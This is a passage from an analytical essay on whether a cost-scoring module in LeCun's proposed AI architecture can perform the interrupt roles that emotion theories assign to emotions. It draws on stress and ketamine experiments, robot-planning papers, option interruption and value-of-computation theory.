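The researchers recruited 80 students and analysed the results of 60. Those in the stress group held a hand in ice water for up to three minutes while a stranger watched and a camera filmed them. The others used warm water, with no stranger or camera. Twenty minutes later, everyone learned to choose between symbols on a screen. One symbol often brought a sip of chocolate milk, and another often brought orange juice.

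Next, each person ate either chocolate pudding or oranges until they wanted no more. Then they chose between the symbols again, but received no chocolate milk or orange juice, so they had to rely on what they had already learned. The unstressed students stopped favouring the symbol for the flavour they had just eaten. The stressed students went on choosing it about as often as the other one.

Schwabe and Wolf concluded that stress had made the students act from habit. But only 28 per cent of the stressed students could say which symbols led to which drinks, compared with 58 per cent of the others. Some may have kept choosing the wrong symbol because they did not know it was wrong. Schwabe and Wolf acknowledged that they could not tell whether stress had affected learning or later performance.

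Smeets, Ashton and colleagues (2023), in *Does stress consistently favor habits over goal-directed behaviors?*, repeated this experiment with 80 people and its follow-up with 95, having published their plans in advance. They did not find the effect in either. However, the unstressed people also kept choosing the food they had just eaten their fill of. If even they were not acting on their goals, the experiments could not show whether stress makes people less goal-directed. Smeets and colleagues suspected that eating one food had put people off both foods.

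Zwosta, Karcz and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for increased habitual or decreased goal-directed action control*, put some of their 129 participants under stress. These participants either did a mock job interview and mental arithmetic in front of a jury or took a test that combined physical and social stress. Everyone then practised pressing particular keys for 784 trials, to win money or avoid losing it. Afterwards the participants had to press keys to produce a given colour, and sometimes the correct key was the opposite of the one they had practised.

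The stressed participants made no more mistakes on those trials than the others, and hesitated no longer. Stress should have caused one or the other if it strengthened habits. The sample was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect more than 99 per cent of the time.

Stress may still shift some people from planning to habit, but a general switch now looks doubtful. Zwosta and colleagues cite experiments in which this shift appeared only in people whose cortisol rose sharply or who had low working memory capacity. *Stress diminishes outcome but enhances response representations during instrumental learning* shows, from recordings of brain activity, that stress weakened the brain's representation of outcomes and strengthened that of responses. Both changes went with more habitual behaviour.

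The failed replications count mainly against one specific idea of what stress reconfigures. They are weaker evidence against control theories of emotion in general, because emotional action in Frijda's theory is flexible and need not be habitual.

### A puff of air and what outlasts it

The most detailed evidence about persistence comes from Kauvar, Richman and colleagues (2025), in *Conserved brain-wide emergence of emotional response from sensory experience in humans and mice*. They aimed short puffs of air at people's eyes. Each person blinked at once, then kept their eyes partly closed for some time after the puff ended. The participants called the puffs unpleasant, and one said "it made me jump!"

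Four healthy volunteers then had the puffs on two days, once with salt water and once with ketamine, a drug that can blunt emotions and make a person feel detached. Under ketamine they still blinked and knew that a puff had come, but the longer closure shrank and they largely stopped describing the puffs as unpleasant.

Kauvar and colleagues recorded brain activity in hospital patients who already had electrodes in their brains because of epilepsy. A signal from each puff spread quickly through much of the brain, and a slower pattern of activity followed. Ketamine shortened the slower activity and left most of the fast signal intact. The researchers found the same two phases in mice, where they could record from thousands of single cells.

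Repeated brief events can build up into a lasting state. When mice received eight puffs in a row, they closed their eyes further with each puff, and the matching brain activity took tens of seconds to fade. The puffs also made the mice less interested in rewards for a while, so the state affected more than their eyes. Under ketamine, each puff still produced a brief response, but the responses didn't build up.

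Kauvar and colleagues could reproduce this in a simple model by changing only how fast the activity fades. After a time t, what remains of an initial level x₀ is

x(t) = x₀e^(−t/τ)

where τ is the time constant. With invented numbers, suppose the puffs come five seconds apart and τ is ten seconds. About 61 per cent of the activity is left when the next puff arrives, and after eight puffs the level is about 2.5 times what one puff produces. If ketamine cuts τ to one second, less than 1 per cent is left each time and there is no build-up.

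Of the 14 patients who had comparable doses of ketamine, Kauvar and colleagues analysed the brain activity of only seven, choosing those whose longer eye closure had fallen under the drug and recovered later. This was a reasonable way to study the effect where it occurred, but it can't show how common the effect is. Some of the other patients were taking medicines that may have weakened the ketamine. Persistent activity is also not unique to emotion. In mice, a neutral tone left some persistent activity too, though it faded sooner, and ketamine also reduced it.

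The experiment is evidence for the kind of lasting state that Oatley and Johnson-Laird describe. It did not test Frijda's stronger requirement, that an emotional aim survives obstacles, because participants only had to stare straight ahead.

### Does the emotion need the interruption?

To show that interruption is part of an emotion, an experimenter would have to prevent only the interruption and find that the emotion had gone. Kauvar and colleagues came closest to this, but they used ketamine to remove persistence rather than interruption. The drug left the fast signal and the blink in place but removed most of the unpleasantness. So in their experiment, noticing an event and reacting to it were not enough for the emotion, and something longer-lasting seemed necessary. This is uncertain because ketamine has many effects. In people, it also reduced some of the fast activity in networks involved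 in attention and emotion.

An interruption may also help cause an emotion without being part of it. The signal from the air puff spreads before the lasting activity builds up, and a mouse may run from the disc within a quarter of a second. If the emotion is the lasting state, the interruption comes first. Fear could then cause more interruptions later, as when someone who has heard a door open keeps stopping to listen.

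## Which of these roles can a module that only scores plans perform?

Scoring can turn a robot away from a fire without any interrupt, but only if the robot perceives the heat, the score gives heat enough weight, and the robot keeps making new plans and scores them before the fire damages it. But the score only changes which plan the robot follows. It does not decide what the robot thinks about or prepare the rest of the machine for an emergency.

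### Turning away without an interrupt

Suppose the delivery robot plans four steps ahead. A plan's cost rises by 1 for each step that ends with the parcel undelivered, and by u × H for heat H, where u is the weight that the configurator gives to heat. If the robot takes the corridor, it delivers the parcel at step 3 but passes a fire with H = 5 at step 2. A detour avoids the heat, but the robot still hasn't delivered the parcel by the end of step 4.

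| Route | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 1 | 1 + 5u | 0 | 0 | 2 + 5u |
| Detour | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

With u = 1, the corridor costs 2 + 5 = 7 and the detour costs 4, so the robot takes the detour. Before the fire started, the corridor cost only 2 and was the better route. The robot's priorities have changed, but no signal suspended anything. The robot simply compared the new costs when it made its next plan at the usual time.

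The best case for the cost module is that its planner can replan after every action, which partly answers Simon. His agent may reach an urgent need too late because it checks its queue only when it finishes a task. LeCun's planner can discard all but the first action of each plan, so the delivery never commits it for more than one step. In Simon's inequality, the wait before the agent can turn to the new need falls from ten minutes to the length of that step. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) lists the agent's ability to refine its plan as it acts, using new observations, as one of the design's strengths.

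A robot like this resembles a cook who looks at the pan every few seconds and so has little need of a smoke alarm.

Scoring also accounts for how much the errand matters. With u = 1, the robot leaves the corridor only if H is greater than 2, so a warm radiator with H = 1 does not divert it. If the parcel is a defibrillator and each undelivered step costs 3, the corridor costs 6 + 5 = 11 and the detour 12, so the robot goes past the fire. An alarm with one fixed heat threshold would stop the robot on both errands, though only one justifies the risk.

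### How the same robot can drive into the fire

The first way is to give heat too little weight. With u = 0.2, the corridor has a cost of 2 + 1 = 3, which is lower than the other route's. This may be the right choice for a robot with a heatproof shell. But if the configurator lowered the weight to keep the robot focused on deliveries, the cost module cannot raise it again, and will correctly calculate from that weight that the corridor has the lower cost.

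Engineers can avoid this problem by making danger a constraint instead of a term in the sum. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends that a planner distinguish reward, safety cost and constraint. A constraint that H must never exceed 3 would rule out the corridor whatever the value of u, much as Simon's chess programs considered only legal moves.

*Pixels to Proofs* (2026) describes one safety method that adds a term to the planner's cost for straying from states known to be safe, and another that can override the planner's actions afterwards. *JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026) also uses a separate safety check, which screens both the candidate plans and the final one. In three sets of closed-loop tests, the system succeeded in 84.4, 82.3 and 99.0 per cent of trials, with no observed constraint violations. But a check that approves a plan in advance may not help if the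 fire starts afterwards. The system's guarantee covers a plan that the robot executes without replanning, and it holds only at the boundaries between blocks of actions.

Perception can also leave out the heat. LeCun notes that only a small part of the perceived world matters for any one task, and in his design the configurator primes perception to extract that part. For a delivery, this might mean door numbers and obstacles on the floor. If the robot's description of the corridor doesn't include heat, the cost module gives the corridor a cost of 2, and the robot chooses it whatever the value of u.

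He also says that common sense lets animals pay special attention to an ambiguous percept, because it may indicate danger. That would be a useful safeguard here, but he does not assign it to the cost module.

*Stuck in Place* (Lee, Lee and Choi, 2026) describes a real planner with this kind of blind spot. It had to push a block into a given position and angle, using an internal code for each camera image. When the experimenters coloured the block red, the code still contained its position but lost much of the information about its angle. A simple readout of the code could explain 95 per cent of the variation in angle before the change and 49 per cent after it. The planner's cost then depended little on the angle, and its success rate fell from 64 to 11 per cent. Nobody had primed the planner to ignore angles, so the case shows only what happens to the score when perception omits something.

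*Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) calls a related fault "physical representation laziness". The internal code still distinguishes one scene from another but lacks physical facts that the planner needs. Extra training on physical quantities improved both prediction and planning, but engineers have to know in advance which quantities will matter, and an emergency may involve one they did not think of.

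The last weakness is timing, because the actor may send several actions at once. Suppose the robot plans before there is any fire, chooses the corridor at a cost of 2 and sends three actions at once. The fire starts after the first action. The second takes the robot into the flames and the third takes it out to the delivery point, and the robot scores no new plans until it gets there.

The cost module was working throughout. In this design, the memory stores the state and its cost after every action, so it would contain a cost of 6 for step 2 before the robot took its third action. But the machine keeps that number for training the critic and has no rule for using it to cancel the third action. The robot therefore continues with its plan, even though it evaluated the fire correctly and in time to stop.

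Sending one action at a time would shorten the delay in Mode-2 but would not help in Mode-1, where the policy chooses each action without using the score. The cost module would record the same 6, and the robot would carry on. According to LeCun, the score cannot easily guide actions in this mode because the only link between an action and its cost is the real world. The machine would have to try different actions to discover the cost of each, which he calls slow and potentially dangerous.

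This is a serious gap, because a robot most needs the fast mode when it has no time to plan. A policy trained to back away from flames could save the robot, but it might fail to recognise a danger unlike those it was trained on.

### One world model, one task at a time

In the corridor example, the robot is already planning its route when the fire appears. Suppose instead that it rolls down the corridor in Mode-1 while its world model works out the order of the afternoon's twenty deliveries. Perception includes the heat this time, and the cost module gives the current state a high cost. To find a way out, the robot has to predict where its actions would lead, but the world model is the only module that can make these predictions, and it is still working on the deliveries.

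The single world model recreates the bottleneck on which Simon based his argument for interrupts. LeCun accepts this limit, writing that planning "mobilizes all the resources of the agent for the task at hand".

To respond to the fire, the robot has to stop using its world model to plan deliveries and use it to think about the fire instead. The cost module can't make this switch, because it only scores states and plans that other modules give it. In the corridor example, it could compare the two routes because the actor had proposed both. While the robot is working on its schedule, the actor proposes different delivery orders, but it doesn't propose that the robot stop scheduling and think about the fire.

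The critic reduces the problem. One of its purposes is to anticipate long-term outcomes with little use of the world model, so it could give the robot an early warning that smoke in the corridor is a bad sign. The robot would still need a way for that warning to take over the world model.

Scoring plans would be enough for an agent with unlimited computation. Its only task would be to keep its total cost low, and if every plan covered deliveries, fires, batteries and people, nothing would have to compete for the world model. But LeCun has the configurator set up perception and the world model for the current task because most of the world is irrelevant to it. A robot that predicted everything would need more computation for each plan, and might have to wait longer before it could score the next one. With limited resources, it has to leave some things out of its plans and needs a way to bring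 them back in when they become urgent.

### A verdict on each role

Scoring helps with noticing. Perception may register hundreds of changes in a corridor, and the cost module identifies the heat as one that matters to the robot. But the module can assign a cost only to what perception detects or the world model predicts, so it can perform only part of this role.

A module that only scores plans comes closest to performing pre-emption. If the robot replans after every action and can do so quickly, a high cost is enough to make it abandon the corridor halfway. It doesn't need a record of the task it dropped, because the undelivered parcel keeps adding 1 to the cost at every step, so the robot will return to the delivery when the fire is out. But the score can change the robot's course only when the robot replans, so it has no such effect in Mode-1 or in the middle of a block of actions.

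A module that only scores plans cannot capture attention, as the robot with twenty deliveries illustrates. A high cost can make the robot reject one plan in favor of another, but it cannot by itself make the robot start planning about something else.

Reconfiguration is a harder case. A planner can choose actions that resemble preparation, such as turning a camera towards the fire or moving nearer to an exit, if it predicts that they will lower the total cost. The cost can also affect several modules at once. LeCun notes that its gradient can pass back through the actor, the world model and perception, for use in planning, reasoning and learning.

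But learning of this kind makes gradual changes that remain after the emergency, whereas Cosmides and Tooby describe a temporary mode. It could also make the wrong changes, since a machine that adjusted its perception simply to lower its discomfort could become worse at seeing fires. A module that only scores plans can therefore lead the machine to choose some of the actions a frightened agent would take, but it doesn't reconfigure the machine.

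Scoring does better with persistence. If the robot backs away and finds a closed door, staying where it is will still have a high predicted cost, so it will look for another way out without needing a separate state of fear to keep it trying. Scoring has difficulty when the cost fluctuates. Suppose the flames flicker, so that H alternates between 5 and 1 while the routes stay the same length. The robot turns towards the detour when H is 5 and the corridor costs 7, then turns back when H is 1 and the corridor costs 3, which Bryson calls dithering.

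A world model that expected the flames to rise again would prevent the machine from dropping its aim when they die down, and so would Dörner's selection threshold. Scoring alone keeps an aim active only while plans for it score best, so it helps with persistence but doesn't guarantee it.

A module that only scores plans gives a robot almost no resistance to deliberate veto. Scarantino's Regular Matt believes that he should stand still but can't bring himself to do it. A robot in Mode-2 that predicted the lowest cost for standing still would stand still, because deciding in that mode consists only of choosing the lowest-cost plan. In this respect it behaves like the marine, Twin Matt. The intrinsic cost offers limited resistance, since learning cannot change it and so the robot can't learn to treat heat as harmless. But the configurator can still turn down the weight on heat, and the planner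 will then follow the new total.

### What built planners do

*V-JEPA 2* (2025), which LeCun co-wrote, describes a planner of the Mode-2 kind that controlled robot arms in two laboratories, using a model trained mainly on video. The planner's cost is again the distance between the predicted end state and a picture of the goal, so a fire beside the arm would affect the cost only by changing that distance.

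*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez et al., 2026) scaled this approach up to 8 billion parameters and kept essentially the same cost function. On the real robot, the model received images from a camera beside the arm and another on its wrist, but the cost function gave the wrist camera's view a weight of zero. Something visible only from the wrist could therefore affect the model's predictions without directly affecting a plan's score.

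Both systems use blocking control, in which the robot finishes each movement before it takes in a new observation or command. The first planner executes one action and then spends 16 seconds planning again. Zholus and colleagues' robot executes two actions per plan and needs several seconds to plan, which they acknowledge is not real time. In simulation, their system replanned after each action.

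To see what this means in an emergency, let p be the time it takes to make a plan, a the time for one action and m the number of actions the robot sends at once. If a fire starts just after the robot has looked, the robot must finish its plan, carry out the actions, look again and make another plan. The longest delay before it responds is

2p + ma

For the 2025 planner this is over 32 seconds. In Yilmaz and Meister's experiment, some mice were running within a quarter of a second.

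The delay in planning by scores varies, however. In *Replanning in Planar Pushing with Learned Dynamics*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used three small networks of about 150,000 parameters each to push a block on a simulated table. A full plan took about 19 milliseconds and an action took 100, so the longest delay would be about 140 milliseconds. A machine this quick could get much of the benefit of an interrupt by replanning constantly, though these networks had to predict only the movements of one block and one pusher.

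Zhang and colleagues also tested how much frequent replanning helps. The planner solved an average of 33.7 of 64 tasks when it replanned at every step, and 16.8 when it replanned every four steps. When it replanned every four steps but searched four times as long each time, it solved 34.2. On this task, searching longer could make up for looking less often. That is unlikely to hold in the corridor, because a longer search can't reveal a fire that hasn't started.

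They then tried four rules that triggered replanning in response to signs that it might be needed, such as a gap between the predicted and observed positions. None was clearly better than a control that replanned on a schedule borrowed from another task. This counts against the idea that a well-timed interrupt is always better than a routine check. But their tasks contained no sudden emergencies, so they didn't test the rules in the cases for which Simon wanted interrupts.

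The built planners give mixed evidence about persistence. To pick up and move an object, the 2025 planner used three goal pictures in turn, switching between them after 4 and then 10 steps. These counts were fixed, so neither success nor failure could make the robot switch early. Zholus and colleagues gave their robot just one final picture, and their larger models recovered from a bad grasp more reliably than the smaller ones. The aim stayed constant for all of them, so pursuing it past an obstacle also seems to depend on how well the machine can predict.

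A constant aim can also keep a machine doing something useless. Lee and colleagues found that their main planner usually failed by stalling. It moved its pusher out and back without shifting the block, while predicting progress each time. In 12 of the 15 settings they examined, stalls made up at least 96 per cent of failures. The true cost was not falling, but the planner did not use that fact to correct its next prediction, and it had nothing like Simon's "discouragement" to make it give up.

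The researchers added a flag that made the planner start afresh when the pusher had barely moved. Success with a T-shaped block rose from 53 to 63 per cent. Another remedy stored the planner's recent prediction errors and used them to correct its later predictions, which raised success to 69 per cent. The results varied too much to rank the two remedies on this block. But the second remedy improved the predictions that the planner scores without using a flag, so some failures to notice a problem can be fixed without an interrupt. *AdaJEPA* (2026) goes further and updates the model itself after every action, before making the next plan.

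Other engineers have added something that can break into a plan. Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *AdaReP*, let a robot keep following an old plan while a monitor checks each new state against the predicted one. The robot replans when the difference d exceeds a tolerance ε, where

ε = ε₀ × exp(−αD) × exp(−βL)

D is the recent average of d, and L estimates how strongly small actions are affecting the state. The constants ε₀, α and β set the starting tolerance and how fast it shrinks. The robot therefore becomes easier to interrupt when its predictions have been poor or when small actions have large effects, as when it pushes a door close to the hinge. In 50 trials on a real arm, this method succeeded 36 times, compared with 34 for replanning at every step, and made over 80 per cent fewer queries to the model.

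This supports Hyvärinen's argument that an agent with limited computation benefits from committing to a plan as long as something can interrupt it. But the trigger is surprise, not cost, so it has the same limits as Dayan and Yu's signal. For example, Cheng and colleagues found that blurred or noisy images caused unnecessary replanning.

Engineers have made similar additions to world action models, a related family that predicts actions and future images together. According to *When to Trust Imagination* (2026), these models normally carry out a whole block of predicted actions before planning again. The paper adds a verifier that stops the block when the prediction no longer seems trustworthy. *Rethink Before You Execute* (2026) describes the standard practice as executing a fixed part of the block, and adds a progress monitor that discards the remaining actions if they would not advance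 the task quickly enough. *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* (2026) does use an energy to signal to a robot arm that it has finished an instruction.

Cheng and colleagues' monitor and the two monitors for world action models can therefore cut a plan short, which the score in the basic planners cannot do. The same planner or model then runs again on the same task. A delivery robot with such a monitor might stop at the first sign of the fire and replan, but it would still be planning how to deliver the parcel.

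## Can an interrupt be computed from costs?

While an agent carries out a plan, it can decide whether to interrupt itself by comparing the cost of continuing with the cost of switching to another plan. If continuing costs 7, the other plan costs 4 and the switch itself costs 1, the agent should interrupt itself, because 7 is greater than the total of 5. A delivery robot with this rule could stop partway through a block of actions that led into a fire.

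If an interrupt is a comparison of costs, a machine that computes costs may already have most of what it needs to produce one. This is the best technical reply to Simon on LeCun's behalf.

### Stopping a course of action early

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, worked out when such an interruption is beneficial. They call a course of action that may take many steps an "option". An option consists of a policy, a set of states in which the agent may start it, and a stopping rule that gives the probability of ending it in each state. In an option for opening a door, for example, the policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it. The agent may start this option only where there is a door, and the option ends when the door is open.

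An agent that follows every option to its end has the same weakness as Simon's agent with a queue. Let Q(s, o) be the total future reward the agent can expect if it continues with option o in state s, and V(s) the total it can expect if it chooses afresh there. Sutton and colleagues' agent interrupts the option when

Q(s, o) < V(s)

(Rewards are better when they are higher and costs when they are lower, so the inequality is the other way round in the example with 7 and 5.) If V′ is the value of the policy with interruptions, then

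V′(s) ≥ V(s) for every state s

The new policy is strictly better from any state where there is some chance that an interruption will follow.

To see why, suppose two agents make the same choices, except that one may interrupt its first option. Both earn the same unless it interrupts, in which case it can expect V from that point on, while the other agent can expect only Q, which is lower. Being allowed to interrupt the first option therefore can't reduce the expected total. The same argument can be repeated for the second option, the third and so on, until the agent may interrupt any of them. The agent doesn't have to use every opportunity, so it can also require a margin before it switches, such as the 1 in the opening example.

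Sutton and colleagues tested the rule on an agent that had to cross a flat space by way of landmarks. Each option took it straight to one of seven landmarks. When the agent had to reach each landmark on its route before turning towards the next, its best route took 600 steps. With interruptions, it turned as soon as doing so was better, which cut the corners and shortened the route to 474 steps. The best possible route took 425. Since the agent had already computed the values while planning, the checks added little work, and they called the gain a "nearly free improvement". *Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options* (2021) extends the result to agents that run indefinitely and try to maximize their average reward per step.

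The agent in the landmarks example interrupts itself because it has found a shorter route, not because anything alarming has happened. A comparison of values can therefore produce an interrupt where few people would see an emotion.

The proof also assumes that Q and V are correct. If a robot computed them before a fire started, or if its perception leaves out heat, the fire changes neither value and the robot carries on. Opposite errors may make it abandon a good plan for a worse one. V also depends on the options the agent already has, so a robot with no option for retreating may continue its delivery because it has no better option.

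### Learning when to stop

In *The Option-Critic Architecture* (2016), the agent learns its stopping rules from experience, along with its policies. The learning depends on the advantage of the current option:

A(s, o) = Q(s, o) − V(s)

Learning makes the agent more likely to stop in states where the advantage is negative and less likely to stop where it is positive. A trained agent can stop in a familiar situation without working out the comparison again.

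Agents that learn this way tend to stop too often. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of the field, explains that an agent may learn to end every option after a single step, so that it no longer has any extended courses of action. *When Waiting is not an Option* (2017) describes a remedy, a charge for stopping called a "deliberation cost". With a charge of η, learning favours stopping only when

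A(s, o) + η < 0

A good value for η is hard to choose. If the charge is too low, the agent keeps switching, and if it is too high, the agent persists with an option after a better one has appeared. *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (Ammoura, Kayal and Daher, 2026) sets the charge to the current option's lead in value over the best alternative, or to zero if it has no lead. With values of 10 and 7, the charge is 3. If the alternative rises to 11, the charge falls to zero and the agent can switch without a charge. The agent could not learn the charge by maximizing its return, because a charge only subtracts from the return and learning would have reduced it to zero.

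The test used a simulated ball that the agent steers around obstacles. After 250 attempts, the goal moved. In the next ten attempts, agents with the new charge reached it 52 per cent of the time and agents with a fixed charge 18 per cent, though results varied widely between runs. The agents were relearning the task from one attempt to the next, so the experiment tests how they adapt to a lasting change, not how they respond to an emergency during an attempt.

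In a second task, Ammoura and colleagues compared several charges on an agent that had to find its way through four rooms. Persisting with an option helped the agent only when it was the right option. With an earlier method, which bases the charge on how long an option has lasted, options ran for 27 steps on average, but the agent needed 69 steps to reach the goal. With the charge based on values, options lasted 3 steps and the agent needed 19.

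So an agent can compute some persistence from values. But this charge vanishes as soon as another option catches up, which is when an agent with two nearly equal aims starts to dither. Dörner's selection threshold, like a fixed charge, would still hold the agent to its current aim.

### Stopping because of a surprise

Control engineers have long used interrupts that involve no comparison of costs. In event-triggered model-predictive control, a controller stores its plan and replans only when some condition is met. The monitor that Cheng and colleagues built works this way. *Adaptive Event-Triggered Model Predictive Coverage Control with Average Update-Rate Regulation* (2026) also uses the gap between the actual and predicted states as its trigger, and its controller replans regardless once the plan reaches a maximum age. The method limits how often the controller replans on average but sets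 no minimum time between plans, so it could respond to two surprises in quick succession.

This trigger responds to good and bad surprises alike. A robot would replan as readily when it unexpectedly found its path clear as when it found a fire there. Cheng and colleagues analysed replanning on a fixed schedule instead, and their bound on the resulting loss can grow exponentially with the number of steps between plans.

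*Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (Goh, Yang and Luan, 2026) uses a similar trigger to switch from a fast policy to a slow planner. A detector measures how far the current state is from the states the policy usually visits, and the planner takes over when that distance is above a threshold. Such a trigger would be a useful addition to LeCun's Mode-1. On simulated movement tasks with added disturbances, the system kept 95 per cent of the planner's performance in half the time per step.

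Without disturbances, planning at every second step, whatever the state, did about as well on average as using the detector in all four of Goh and colleagues' groups of tasks. Novelty is also a poor guide to danger. A strange poster would set off the detector, but a hazard that the policy had often met in training might not.

Other systems interrupt themselves when something fails. In *ChunkAct* (2026), a robot runs a prepared series of actions and returns control to its planner, a language model, only if one of the stages fails. It also sends a code for the type of failure, so the signal has content, which the emotion signals of Oatley and Johnson-Laird lack. But this kind of interrupt can miss danger, because a robot could roll through flames and still complete every stage of a delivery.

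The progress monitor in *Rethink Before You Execute* comes closer to comparing values, but it covers only the current task, so it would register a fire only if the fire slowed the delivery.

Values can also determine in advance how long an agent commits to a sequence of actions. Shin, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Guided Adaptive Action Chunking for Reinforcement Learning*, train a critic to estimate the value of carrying out the first action of a sequence, the first two, the first three and so on, before making a new decision. The agent picks the length with the highest value. In a maze, it chose short sequences near corners and longer ones on predictable stretches. Choosing the length this way outperformed fixed lengths in most of the environments they tried. But the agent has no interrupt, so if a fire starts during the sequence, it will not reconsider until the end. An event-triggered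 controller does have an interrupt, but one that does not use value.

### Paying for the check

Comparing costs takes time and computation, which an agent in danger may not have. The standard way to account for this is the "value of computation", which the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed in the late 1980s and early 1990s. *Learning to select computations* (2017) explains it as the expected improvement in the agent's decision minus the cost of the computation. The agent keeps performing the computation with the highest value until none has a positive value, then acts.

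In the opening example, an agent that discovers the danger saves 7 − 5 = 2. If the probability of danger is p and a check that would reveal it costs 0.02, the value of the check is

2p − 0.02

so the agent should check whenever p is above 1 per cent.

Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, applied the idea to the board game Othello. Their program soundly beat one that used a standard search method, and it examined significantly fewer positions. Both programs scored positions with the same evaluation function, so theirs won because of how it chose which positions to examine. This supports Simon's view that control matters in its own right.

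Researchers still use this approach. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies it to how language models reason, and *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) uses it to explain the design of agents that operate a computer through its screen.

Working out the value of a computation also takes computation. One shortcut is to value only the next step of thinking, as if the agent had to act straight afterwards. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, show that this rule tends to stop the agent's thinking too early, because changing a decision often takes more than one step. A single glance at a faint orange glow might not alter a robot's route, so the rule would give the glance no value, even if three glances would reveal a fire.

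Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, use Russell and Wefald's model to decide when an agent should reconsider what it intends to do. The philosopher Fabrizio Cariani doubts that this is the right approach. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, also objects to comparing the overall desirability of the current plan with that of an alternative. An agent has to deliberate to find out how desirable a plan is overall, so a check that needs this information saves almost nothing. He proposes that an agent reconsider when an alternative is much better on a single factor that it can assess at little or no cost:

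dᵢ(alternative) − dᵢ(current) > τᵢ

Here dᵢ measures how well a plan does on factor i, and τᵢ is the threshold for that factor. In LeCun's machine, the separate terms of the intrinsic cost could serve as factors. A large difference in heat would be enough to reopen planning, without the machine first computing the total cost of each route.

This is very close to Simon's account of hunger and thirst, in which each drive has its own threshold. It also resembles Sloman's insistence, because it is a quick estimate that can be wrong. The agent considers an alternative that passes Cariani's test but may still reject it, as with a motive that gets through Sloman's filter. Cariani works through an example but has not tested the rule in simulation. The objection behind the rule is weaker against Sutton and colleagues, whose agent has already computed its values, than against a machine that must run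 its world model to find each route's cost.

### Does this favour LeCun or Simon?

A rational interrupt requires much more than a cost score. The agent must keep evaluating its plan while carrying it out, compare the result with an alternative, and have a connection that lets the comparison stop the plan. Suppose two robots have the same sensors and the same costs, but only one has this connection. Both calculate that continuing costs 7 and switching costs 5, but only the robot with the connection stops.

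A cost module does not automatically include the connection, since engineers have built planners that score plans without it. LeCun could add it fairly easily, because his machine already stores the cost of each state as it acts. One might argue on his behalf that any sensible designer would add it, because the interruption takes almost no extra work and never makes things worse if the values are correct. People evidently have a similar connection, since colours that once earned them money can still draw their attention.

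An interrupt may need no special kind of information, as the cost view holds. Costs can supply the trigger in many cases, although surprise is a better trigger in others. But every interrupt described here also has a mechanism for setting the current task aside, which supports Simon's claim that an agent needs one and suggests that scoring is not enough by itself.

An agent that compares values during execution gets pre-emption and some persistence. It could also get attention capture if it could choose to think, as Russell and Wefald's program did. It could then stop scheduling deliveries when thinking about a fire was worth more. LeCun's actor proposes only actions, so a designer would have to add "think about the fire" to the machine's choices. The machine would also need a way to estimate the value of that thought with little computation while its world model was busy.

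A machine that used one set of values for everything could still deliberately veto any interrupt. Interrupts could resist a veto if a quick estimate triggered them and a slower planner made the decisions. Suppose the planner works out that an orange light is only a sunset, but the quick estimate stays high. The machine would keep interrupting itself over a danger it had already dismissed, which is similar to perturbance.

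None of these rules reconfigures the rest of the system. When a robot abandons a delivery and starts to retreat, it follows a different policy, but its perception may keep its old settings. Comparing values might help decide when such settings should change. *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026), for example, applies the option-critic's stopping rule inside neural networks that use only some of their parts at a time. The robot would still need a way to determine which settings suit an escape and to change them together.

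## Could a configurator or meta-controller supply what is missing?

The configurator in LeCun's design could do much of what scoring cannot. It can change what the robot perceives, what it predicts and which costs matter most, all together. But LeCun does not say what would trigger these changes when a fire starts. In March 2026 he, Emmanuel Dupoux and Jitendra Malik proposed System M, a controller that switches an agent's parts on and off in response to signals that include pain and signs of danger.

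### What the configurator controls

LeCun calls the configurator the main controller of the agent. It takes input from all the other modules, and it can route signals, activate parts of a network and focus attention. If a module is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, the configurator can do this by adding a few extra items to the module's input, which change how the network relates the other items to one another.

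The configurator lets a machine use the same circuits for one task after another and share knowledge between tasks, because only a small part of the world model needs adjusting for each. A robot with one world model for deliveries and another for evacuations would have to learn how doors open separately for each.

In perception, the configurator selects what to look for. LeCun compares this to how people can prepare themselves to find an item in a cluttered drawer or spot fruit in a forest. The configurator can also influence which of several possible futures the world model tends to predict. LeCun suggests using this to favour "good" trajectories, but in an emergency a configurator could presumably also make the robot's world model predict the worst ways a fire might spread.

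The configurator also sets up the policy that chooses actions in Mode-1, where the cost has no influence. It could therefore prepare a robot to act quickly in danger, which a module that only scores plans cannot do.

In the cost module, the configurator sets the weights and gives the critic a subgoal to measure, such as whether a nut is on its screw. LeCun thinks setting subgoals may be the configurator's most important function. But he leaves open how it could learn to break a complex task into subgoals, and calls the configurator the "most mysterious" part of his proposal. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) repeats an earlier criticism that the configurator is underspecified.

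Engineers have since found one way to produce subgoals without a configurator. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, describes a planner built from a stack of world models, each predicting further ahead than the one below. The top level plans towards the final goal in large steps, and the first state it predicts becomes the subgoal for the next level down. The bottom level produces the movements. In a simulated maze, a four-legged "ant" succeeded in 73 per cent of trials with three levels and 18 per cent with one, and the three-level planner used less computation.

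This planner finds subgoals for a goal that someone has given it as an image. It cannot replace that goal in an emergency, and stacking levels might even make emergencies harder to notice. In some environments, the upper levels kept information about what changed slowly and lost what they could not predict far ahead. In a simulation with four rooms, they kept the agent's position but lost much of the information about a second object, which moved around and sometimes jumped somewhere random. A fire that has just broken out is also hard to predict, so the level that chooses the subgoals might be the last to represent it.

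### What the configurator could do in an emergency

Of the control roles, reconfiguration suits the configurator best. When a fire starts, the configurator could prepare perception to find smoke and exits, set the world model to predict escape routes, select a policy for backing away and increase the cost module's weight on heat. These changes would be temporary, unlike those the machine makes by learning.

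The configurator can also capture attention. If the world model is being used to plan the order of twenty deliveries, the configurator is the module that could switch it to the fire.

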